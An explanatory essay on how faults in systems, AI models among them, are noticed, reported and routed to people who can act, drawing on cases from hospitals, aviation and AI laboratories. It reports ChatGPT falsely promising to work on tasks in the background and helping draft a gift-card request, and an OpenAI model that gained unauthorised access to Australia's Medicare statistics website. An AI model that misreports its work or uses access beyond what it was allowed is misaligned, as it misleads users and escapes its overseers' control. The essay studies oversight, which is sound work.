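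Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. These measures did not prevent a similar episode in March and April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were involved, early complaints again looked like normal variation, and tests did not reproduce the problem at first. One change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused it to keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

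The bug got past Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and internal use by staff, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Staff often used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and Anthropic said more of them would now use the public version. This time the faults were in the products built around the model, so better tests of the servers might not have caught them. Anthropic said the fixes were possible because users sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

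### Users' reactions as a signal

Users who get a bad answer may not file a report, but their next message may show that they are annoyed or upset. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such reactions to find unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT. Where users' settings allow it, AI models read past conversations and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group similar cases.

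Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. The error became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

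The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to specify the fault in advance. But if violations are rare, they remain rare even at double the rate. If 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with worsening mood would, and the other 98% would be false alarms unless the second step filtered them out. More capable AI models did better in OpenAI's tests of this step, but those tests contained a higher share of problem cases than real traffic does, so a larger share of the flags would be false in real use.

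The method can also miss harm that doesn't upset the user. In one case, ChatGPT helped write a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The AI reviewer flagged the conversation because the message itself described distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The reviewer might have missed the same request in a cheerful message.

### Silence and test signals

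When a monitor raises no alerts, either nothing is wrong or the monitor has stopped working. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that broken alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston went unnoticed for years. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. It kept working for patients already on the drug, whose records still had the old code, and failed for those who started later. The number of alerts therefore fell only gradually.

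One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for test patients during a demonstration. Staff fixed it the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that the hospital had missed 9,774 alerts, though several could concern the same patient. They then charted all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not appeared for 850 days. By contrast, when a software upgrade produced far too many alerts, including one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, many users reported the problem immediately.

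Tracking the number of alerts can reveal some of these failures. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for unusual changes in how often 226 alerts appeared. This method works best for alerts that are normally frequent. If a working monitor raises one alert a month on average, at random times, it will raise none in 37% of months and none in 5% of three-month periods. An overseer would have to wait about three months without an alert before the silence was good evidence of a fault.

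Staff can detect failures sooner by regularly entering a made-up case that should trigger an alert. If no alert arrives, something is broken. Entering a fictional two-year-old with no lead test each month could have revealed within a month that the reminder was not appearing. The test should cover the whole route to the person who handles real alerts, because a working monitor may be sending its messages to someone who has left the organisation.

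The test cases also have to resemble new real cases. A test patient created before November 2009 would still have had amiodarone's old code and would have triggered the alert every time, hiding the fault. Staff would have needed to create a new test patient with the current code and an amiodarone start date more than a year in the past.

Test signals can also measure how much a monitor misses, which the team in the false-alarm example could not learn from random samples. If the team plants 200 harmful test sessions and the monitor flags 190 of them, the monitor catches about 95% of sessions like these, give or take three percentage points. It may do much worse on kinds of harm the team did not think to plant.

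## Whether people report what they see

Someone who notices a fault may still decide not to report it. People stay silent because they fear punishment, believe nothing will change, don't want the extra work, or doubt that the problem counts as something to report. These reasons need different remedies. For example, a promise not to punish anyone won't lead a nurse to report an event if she doesn't realise that it counts as harm.

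### Fear and futility

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, who were also part-time MBA students, about raising problems with their superiors. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important. About a third had kept quiet about faults in how their organisation worked or ideas for improving it.

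The most common fear, which 30% mentioned, was that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Slightly fewer mentioned damage to working relationships (27.5%), the belief that speaking up was pointless (25%), and retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5%). In a sample of 40, each figure differs from the next by one person, so the order means little. But the answers suggest that formal punishment is only one of several things people fear. An employer can forbid managers to dismiss people who raise concerns, but can't easily stop colleagues from leaving a "troublemaker" out of discussions, and many people can't do their jobs without their colleagues' help.

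Whole teams can stay silent about an issue they all know about. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the issue and were also reluctant to raise it. One man at an electronics firm said that all his colleagues were frustrated by a system that didn't work properly, and that nobody in Texas was responding.

Later research suggests that futility may matter at least as much as fear. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a research summary from a society of organisational psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be the more common reason for silence. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan combined earlier studies and found that speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. How much people spoke up was more closely linked to whether they thought they had influence, while how much they held back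 was more closely linked to psychological safety, the sense that they could speak without suffering for it. These are correlations, but they suggest that an employer who removes the fear may still not get many reports.

A rough calculation shows how the chance of a fix and the risk of reprisal interact. Suppose an engineer would give up 20 hours to see a fault fixed, but thinks a report has only a 10% chance of leading to a fix. Reporting is then worth two hours to the engineer. If it takes one hour and carries a 1% risk of a reprisal as bad as losing 200 hours, the expected loss is three hours, so the engineer stays silent. Either removing the risk of reprisal, which cuts the expected loss to one hour, or doubling the chance of a fix, which raises the value of reporting to four, would be enough to change that. But if the engineer sees no chance of a fix, no amount of protection makes reporting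 worthwhile. Real people weigh these risks less calmly. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily recall bad outcomes, and so may overestimate the danger.

The effort of reporting matters most for small, recurring problems. A radiologist who sees five doubtful AI findings in a shift, and needs ten minutes to fill in a form for each, would spend 50 minutes on reports. A button that saves the scan, the AI tool's output and the radiologist's correction could reduce this to a minute or two, and would also give the safety officer better evidence.

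### Software engineers who spoke up

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software practitioners whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Respondents had an average of 17 years of programming experience. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

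Concerns ranged from a single bug to a company's whole business. The narrower ones were easier to resolve, but whether they were resolved still depended on what the organisation wanted. One engineer noticed a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-publicised crane accidents had recently made everyone nervous, so the company investigated and found a data entry error.

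Another engineer had to write code that rounded property coordinates, which could wrongly deny some owners flood insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", so that somebody would check properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. In a third case, a manager agreed that an app shouldn't track workers when they were away from the site, but rejected the engineer's fix as too much work.

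All three engineers noticed and reported a problem, and two offered a repair. The outcome depended on whether someone with authority thought a fix was worth the cost. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, because even these fairly well-paid and employable people often lacked the power to get problems fixed.

Personal circumstances affected who could risk speaking up. Objecting was easier for people with savings and harder for those with dependants or a work visa that would expire soon after they lost the job. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking, but some respondents also found it hard to raise concerns with a friendly boss, so a pleasant workplace is not good evidence that people report what they see. One interviewee found it easier to raise concerns when working remotely, because he cared less what his manager thought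 of him.

The respondents volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. A larger survey by researchers in Oslo gives some idea. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), it found that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. However, some may have objected to the project at the time, or recognised its harm only later.

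### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, an airliner crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, to this accident.

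NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how the system handles a report:

1. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers, drone crews and others in aviation may describe an unsafe event or a hazard, online or by post.
2. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA may send an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. The alert leaves out anything that could identify the reporter.
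4. Analysts select some reports for closer study. They may phone the reporter to clarify a point, and they combine reports of the same event into one record.
5. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date, and deletes its own copy of those details. It destroys the original report, and the record without names enters a public database.

The returned strip matters because it proves that the person filed a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, treats a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous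 five years. The person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they became aware of it or should have.

This arrangement rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. It offers little to someone who notices a fault they had no part in, such as a radiologist who sees an AI tool misread a scan. It would help more with a radiologist who accepted a wrong finding and discovered the error a week later. That person has a reason to keep quiet but knows how the tool misled an expert.

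NASA runs the system because people might not trust the regulator, the FAA. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the programme. The reports are confidential but not anonymous. NASA keeps a record of who sent each one until it has finished the analysis, so an analyst can phone the sender with a question.

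NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, 69% of them from pilots and 3% from air traffic controllers. It issued 36 alerts that month, or roughly one for every 250 reports.

What happens after an alert is less clear. ASRS has no authority to correct problems itself. NASA cites three alerts from 2023 as successes. After one, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and expected to correct them by October. After the third, an airport traced a problem to a controller's wrong instruction and was working with staff to prevent a repeat.

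These are plausible fixes, but NASA picked the examples, and all three responses describe work that was planned or under way. In its anniversary account, NASA does not say how many of the more than 8,150 alerts it has issued led to a change. It also credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

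The number of reports is also hard to interpret. In 2023, NASA welcomed a large increase over 2020 as a sign that people were willing to report, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. But 2020 was a pandemic year, with 65,656 reports, and the 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 107,879 received in 2019. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a separate programme, where monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF, an air charter safety group, suggests that flying may have become safer or that fewer people may have been reporting.

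### Harm that hospitals miss

To learn what share of problems people report, someone has to find the problems independently. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice for hospitals. Its reviewers identified patients harmed by medical care, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded the harm.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) covered patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. All 189 hospitals surveyed had incident reporting systems, yet staff reported only an estimated 14% of harmful events. Hospital administrators said that staff did not consider about 62% of all harmful events reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases.

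Doubt about what counts therefore seems to have been the biggest obstacle. However, these explanations came from administrators, and a nurse who kept quiet out of fear would be unlikely to tell them. Some of the 25% may be such cases.

The 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covered patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, the hospitals missed 49% and captured 35%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

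The 14% figure from 2012 covers incident reporting systems, while the later figure of 35% also includes other ways of detecting harm, so the increase doesn't show that reporting more than doubled. Hospitals found most of the events in the later figure by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. Staff may have been reporting about as little as before, while hospitals got better at finding harm in other ways.

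Few of the recorded events led to changes. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. At the 14% reporting rate, fewer than 2 in 100 harmful events led to a policy change. In the later study, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and made improvements after 11. If those 48 were typical, about 8 in 100 harmful events led to an improvement. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG still listed it as unimplemented in its most recent update.

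Low reporting rates are especially damaging when a fault shows up only as a pattern. In the earlier example, eight radiologists each see one missed bleed. Suppose the safety officer needs at least two reports to suspect a connection. If each radiologist independently has a 14% chance of reporting, the officer gets two or more reports only 31% of the time, and none 30% of the time. If the chance rises to 35%, the officer gets at least two reports 83% of the time. A channel can therefore detect most faults of this kind even when most individual cases go unreported.

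### What reporters hear back

If people stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, telling them what their reports achieved should help. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia. Around six in ten of each group named a lack of feedback as a barrier, more than named any other. *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans, Smith and colleagues, 2007) then tested a package of training, easier ways to report, changes in how managers handled reports, and more feedback. Reporting rose compared with similar units without the package. Because the researchers introduced everything together, the trial can't show how much of the rise was due to feedback.

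Feedback also has to be honest about results. A message saying that an engineer has changed the software gives the reporter a reason to report again, unlike an automatic thank-you followed by months of silence.

Protecting a reporter's identity can make feedback harder. Once NASA has returned the strip and deleted the name, it can no longer write to that person about what happened next. Instead it publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, with extracts from reports and the lessons NASA draws from them. Pilots can see that someone reads the reports, even if they never learn whether their own led to a change.

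### Channels inside AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out how employees, contractors and interns can report problems. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of the company's AI safety rules, from AI safety concerns, which include unsafe model behaviour and weak safeguards. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns during normal work, since judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the company's Compliance team or use its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports.

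The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, included a process for reporting breaches of the policy. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. This channel is separate from the incident reports that companies must send to the state.

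| Channel | Who receives the report | What the reporter hears | How directors hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, among others | The company aims to acknowledge within 2 working days, and gives an update within 30 days except in unusual circumstances | The company may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on seriousness |
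| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Compliance or the Integrity Line, if normal discussion is not enough | Compliance says when the review has ended | Compliance may escalate to the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, breach of the safety policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed schedule | The officer updates the board on substantial cases and trends, and reports about the officer can go to a director |
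| SB 53 | The company | Monthly updates on the investigation and the response | At least quarterly, except for any director or officer whom the report accuses |

SB 53 has the firmest timetable but a narrow scope. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and their reports must concern a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who notices that a model gives worse answers to people writing in their second language would need another channel. OpenAI's policy would cover that concern, but its 2-day and 30-day targets apply only to misconduct.

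OpenAI says its review of safety concerns, which it distinguishes from a formal investigation, checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that they are and leave the decision as it stands. This is reasonable when experts disagree in good faith, but someone can then use the channel correctly, get an answer, and see no change to the model. Staff who come to expect this may stop reporting concerns, even if they feel safe raising them.

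OpenAI also forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who raised a concern. That addresses the fear of becoming an outcast that Milliken and colleagues heard about. The Integrity Line lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter questions, and the company says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify anyone. But the contents of a report can reveal who wrote it. If only three people have seen a particular test result, a manager who reads about it can narrow the reporter down to those three. And Compliance works for the company that built the model, whereas NASA is independent of both the airlines and the regulator.

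There is little public evidence of how much staff use these channels. OpenAI's policy contains no figures on how many concerns people raise, how long reviews take or how often a model changes as a result. SB 53 requires companies to update directors and the people who report concerns, but doesn't require them to publish those updates. From 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, but the summary won't include concerns that stay inside a company.

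Counts of reports would help but have the same ambiguity as the aviation figures. A laboratory could learn more by copying the inspector general's method. For each serious fault it found through a test, a customer or a journalist, it could ask whether anyone on staff had noticed the fault earlier, whether that person had reported it, and if not, why not. Someone outside the management chain would have to ask these questions, or people who had been afraid to report might not say so.

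### Researchers outside the company

People outside a laboratory also find faults in its models, and they face different risks. Testing a model for harmful behaviour may breach the provider's terms of use, so a researcher who reports a flaw could lose access to the model or face legal action. Some also don't know where to send a report, as participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops pointed out.

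Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose borrowing from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Researchers would submit a standard report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw, and gives enough information for others to reproduce it. Providers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues also propose shared infrastructure for passing reports on, because a flaw in one company's model may affect other models and the products built on them.

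Like the FAA's waiver, the legal promise gives people limited protection if they report and meet certain conditions. It would address fear, and a standard form would reduce effort and doubt about what to include. Neither would do much about the sense that reporting is futile. A researcher who sends a complete report to a provider and hears nothing for six months has little reason to send another, and may decide to publish the flaw instead.

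## Getting a report to someone who can act

A report can sit unread, go to a team that can't change the system, or reach several people who each leave it to the others. Suppose a radiologist finds on a Tuesday morning that the hospital's AI tool has missed a bleed. A working route would handle the report like this:

1. The radiologist sends it to the one address that the hospital uses for faults in all its AI tools.
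2. A person on duty replies that they have read it and says what will happen next.
3. That person triages it by how much harm the fault could do and how soon.
4. They assign the report to one named owner, who accepts it.
5. The owner has a fixed time to decide what to do.
6. If the time runs out, software escalates the report to the next person in line.

A single entry point adds a handover but can still save time. Suppose staff who choose a team themselves choose the wrong one 30% of the time, and each mistake delays the report by five days. The average delay is then 1.5 days. If a central desk takes half a day to pass on each report and misdirects only 5% of them, the average delay is 0.75 days. Half a day is too long for an urgent report, so the desk also needs a phone number that someone always answers.

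Response time has to be measured from when the report arrives. If it is measured from when somebody opens the message, a report can wait in an inbox for a week and still count as answered on time. Escalation should be automatic because otherwise the person who reported the fault has to complain that nobody has dealt with it. Many employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed kept quiet for fear of being seen as complainers, and chasing a manager is harder than filing a form.

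The time limits should depend on the severity of the fault. A hospital might use limits like these, which are only an illustration:

| Severity | Example | Someone accepts the report within | The owner decides within | Who hears next if a limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The tool has missed bleeds in several patients today | 15 minutes, by phone | 2 hours | The clinical lead, then the medical director |
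| Serious | The tool often misreads scans from one make of scanner, but radiologists are catching the errors | 4 hours | 2 working days | The head of the radiology governance committee |
| Routine | The tool drafts clumsy wording for reports | 2 working days | 1 month | The head of digital health |

The person doing triage must be able to change a report's severity rating later, for example when eight separate reports of a missed bleed turn out to be related.

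### How software teams stay reachable

Google's *Being On-Call* describes how the company's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, respond to faults. An engineer on call carries a device, usually a phone, that receives urgent alerts called pages. The engineer must be ready to work on the system within an agreed time, typically 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones.

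Google relates response times to how much failure it will accept. A service that has to work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so an engineer who took half an hour to respond would use up more than twice the allowance. The same reasoning applies to wrong decisions. If a fault causes a system to make 20 wrong decisions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and the operator will tolerate no more than 10 per fault, people have 12 hours to notice the fault and pause the system.

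Many teams also have a secondary engineer on call, who in some teams receives any page the primary engineer misses. If each person answers 90% of pages within 5 minutes, 10% are still unanswered after the first engineer's 5 minutes. Sending those to a second engineer reduces this to 1% after 10 minutes, and adding a third person reduces it to 0.1% after 15 minutes. But a common cause, such as a phone network outage, could make all three miss the same page.

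Google also limits the workload of engineers on call. It found that an incident takes 6 hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing up what happened, so an engineer can handle at most two in a 12-hour shift. If three arrived in every shift, one would be left over each time, and after two weeks of day and night shifts the team would have 28 unfinished incidents, or 168 hours of work.

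Google's engineers may spend no more than 25% of their time on call. With two people on call at all times, a team at one site needs at least eight members, each on call one week in four. For a team split between two sites, Google recommends at least six people at each, and the split can also spare everyone night shifts. These numbers help show whether an organisation has enough staff to keep a promise to answer reports about its AI systems at any hour. If it has only three people and wants two on call, each will be on call two-thirds of the time.

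Every page should require action, and alerts about the same incident should be grouped so that the engineer gets roughly one page per incident. If a system keeps producing too much work, the reliability engineers can in extreme cases "give back the pager", and the system's developers then handle the pages until they have improved it. Google says this is rare, but the possibility gives developers a reason to fix recurring faults.

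Too little work is also a problem, since people who rarely handle incidents lose touch with the system. Google wants each engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter and uses practice exercises to keep skills up. An AI oversight desk may go months without an urgent report, so its staff probably need practice exercises more than a busy software team.

Reports that can wait until working hours become tickets in a queue. According to O'Reilly's *Dealing with Interrupts*, some teams assign tickets to members at random, while others expect members to pick them up as needed. Some Google teams decide how to manage this work based on the expected response time and the usual backlog. Random assignment at least gives every ticket an owner. If people choose which tickets to take, a tedious or difficult one may stay in the queue until someone complains.

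When an incident involves several teams, or nobody can say how long it will last, Google suggests a formal procedure. Its companion chapter *Managing Incidents* puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of assigning roles and filling any not assigned to someone else. Others do the technical work and keep everyone informed. At the end of a shift, the commander explicitly hands over command to a successor and stays on the call until the successor accepts.

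Google credits its approach with reliable services and a sustainable workload, but it doesn't compare its teams with similar ones that work differently. Its methods also suit outages, which can trigger a page within minutes, better than subtle errors. Software that unfairly marks down some job applicants may never trigger a page, so on-call practice can speed up the response only after someone notices the problem.

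### Confirmed receipt in medicine

In a hospital, the person who first sees a dangerous test result is often not the one treating the patient. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has long required each hospital to define which results are critical, who reports them to whom, and how quickly. When someone gives a critical result by phone, the listener writes it down and reads it back so that the caller can correct any mistakes.

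Reading a report back to the caller catches errors. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) found errors in 29 of 822 calls from hospital laboratories, or 3.5%. That share is small, but the check takes only a few seconds, and a doctor who writes down the wrong patient's name may treat the wrong person.

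People who understand a message may still not act on it. *Timely follow-up of abnormal diagnostic imaging test results in an outpatient setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at an American veterans' hospital and its clinics. After two weeks, clinicians had not acknowledged 18% of the alerts. After four weeks, 7.7% of all the alerts had not led to timely follow-up. The rate was 7.3% for acknowledged alerts and 9.7% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

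Sending an alert to two clinicians instead of one was associated with about twice the odds that nobody followed it up in time. Each clinician may have assumed the other would do it. The odds were much lower when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician. These are associations, and radiologists may have chosen to call about the patients who most obviously needed attention. Still, the associations are a good reason to give each report a single owner and to phone that person when the matter is serious.

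A useful acknowledgement of an AI fault would restate the problem, name who is responsible for it, and say when they will decide what to do. The owner might write to the radiologist who reported the fault: "The tool is missing bleeds on scans from the new scanner. I'm responsible for this and will decide by 4 p.m. whether to suspend it." The radiologist can then correct the owner if the problem affects two scanners, and everyone can tell if the decision is late.

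### Who should receive the reports

Organisations can send reports to the team that runs the product, to a central desk, to an independent risk team or directly to the board. None of these is the best choice on all three of speed, knowledge and freedom from conflicts of interest.

| Who receives reports | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product team | Fastest, because it can start a repair at once | Knows the system best, but may not know how it affects people | High, because reports criticise its work and repairs delay its plans |
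| A central desk | One handover slower, but misdirects fewer reports | Can see patterns across systems, but needs others to explain them | Depends on whom the desk answers to |
| An independent risk team | Slower, because it needs the product team's help to diagnose and repair faults | Knows the risks and rules, but often not the code | Lower, if product managers don't control its budget or careers |
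| The board | Slow, unless a director can act between meetings | Usually knows least about the system | Low towards the product team, but directors also want the company to succeed |

Self-monitoring by a product team works well when the fault is clear and the team wants to fix it, as with the crane simulation that Widder and colleagues described. The engineer who objected to the flood insurance software also raised his concern in a conversation at work, but the person he told had a reason to reject it.

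Specialist teams also have trouble getting companies to act. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in companies for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that much of the work depended on individual initiative, and that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. Reorganisations can also break a reporting channel that depends on knowing the right colleague, so reports should go to a post that somebody always fills.

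Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines of defence" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors now calls the Three Lines Model. The first line consists of the teams that make and run products, who manage the risks of their own work. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board.

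Schuett (2023) argues in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the model could help AI companies find gaps in how they handle risk and help boards oversee management, but he does not test this at companies that have adopted it. Banks have used the model for longer, with mixed results. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) list weaknesses including poor incentives in the first line and too little independence and expertise in the second. A risk team can therefore be formally separate from the product team and still depend on it for information and approval.

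The model also does not specify who answers a report at 3 a.m. It assigns responsibility for types of risk, so an organisation can use it and still have no working channel for getting a specific report to a specific person.

A direct line to the board would be too slow for most faults. If a board meets every 90 days and reports arrive at random times, the average report waits 45 days for a meeting. Directors would also receive many reports that a technician could have resolved. A direct line is most useful when the report concerns senior managers or when they have repeatedly missed deadlines.

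The arrangements work better together. A central desk can receive every report and start timing the response, while an owner in the product team makes the repair. An independent risk team can see the same queue and take up any report that is overdue or that the owner closed without a fix. The board hears about the few cases the risk team can't resolve. Most reports are then handled quickly by people who know the product, but the product team can't quietly drop the ones it dislikes. A small company won't have the staff for all this, but it can at least name someone outside the product team to see every report.

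### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had given the model a research question about spending on medicines. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

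The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The website belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Stage | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices | 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. | 12 August, by which date its security team had documented the incident | Up to 54 days |
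| OpenAI tells the agency | 12 August | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| The agency sees the email | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 11 September | 15 September | About 4 days |
| The prime minister's office hears | 15 September | 19 September, nine days after the email | About 4 days |
| Total | 19 June | 19 September | 92 days |

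News reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, usually give the delay before the email as 84 days. That is the gap between 18 June, the US date of the access, and 10 September, the Australian date of the email. With both dates in Australian time, the gap is 83 days.

OpenAI was responsible for about 90% of the 92 days. If Services Australia had read the email immediately, it would have saved a day and a half, or less than 2% of the total. These percentages measure time, not harm, but they show which stages could have been shortened the most.

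The longest delay came before anyone noticed the access. OpenAI found it only because an earlier incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had led the company to review old training and test runs. Services Australia had not detected it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

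Monitoring by the team running the tests could have shortened this stage most, if it had paged someone while the model was still working. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent review, but this is hard to check for this case. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that, according to OpenAI, newer monitoring has since caught a model with unintended internet access during another training run, and that people then stopped it. A central desk or a line to the board would not have helped during these 54 days, because there was no report to send.

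OpenAI caused the next delay by deciding to wait before telling Services Australia about the access, which it had known about for at least 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a similar explanation, that OpenAI was "validating and investigating the facts".

Companies have reason to check before they send a warning, because a mistaken one wastes the recipient's time, and people may stop reading if they receive many of them. OpenAI had a lot to check, since its review covered billions of runs, but it could have sent a short notice marked as preliminary while it continued to investigate. If its rules had required a first notice within 72 hours of documenting access to someone else's system, Services Australia would have received one roughly 26 days earlier.

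An independent risk team with the authority to send that notice would have been best for this stage. The staff investigating the incident had good reason to want more time, and the company had an obvious interest in not announcing a breach too soon. A central desk could have tracked the deadline, but it would also have needed the authority to contact the agency when the deadline passed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. Either Altman knew about the breach and missed a chance to tell the government nine days before the email, or he still hadn't been told 20 days after his staff documented it. A direct line to senior leaders is useful only if someone has decided which incidents they must hear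 about.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI sent its report to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes it as the inbox that researchers usually use to report possible vulnerabilities. A researcher who had found a flaw in the website would have been right to use it, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already used the flaw.

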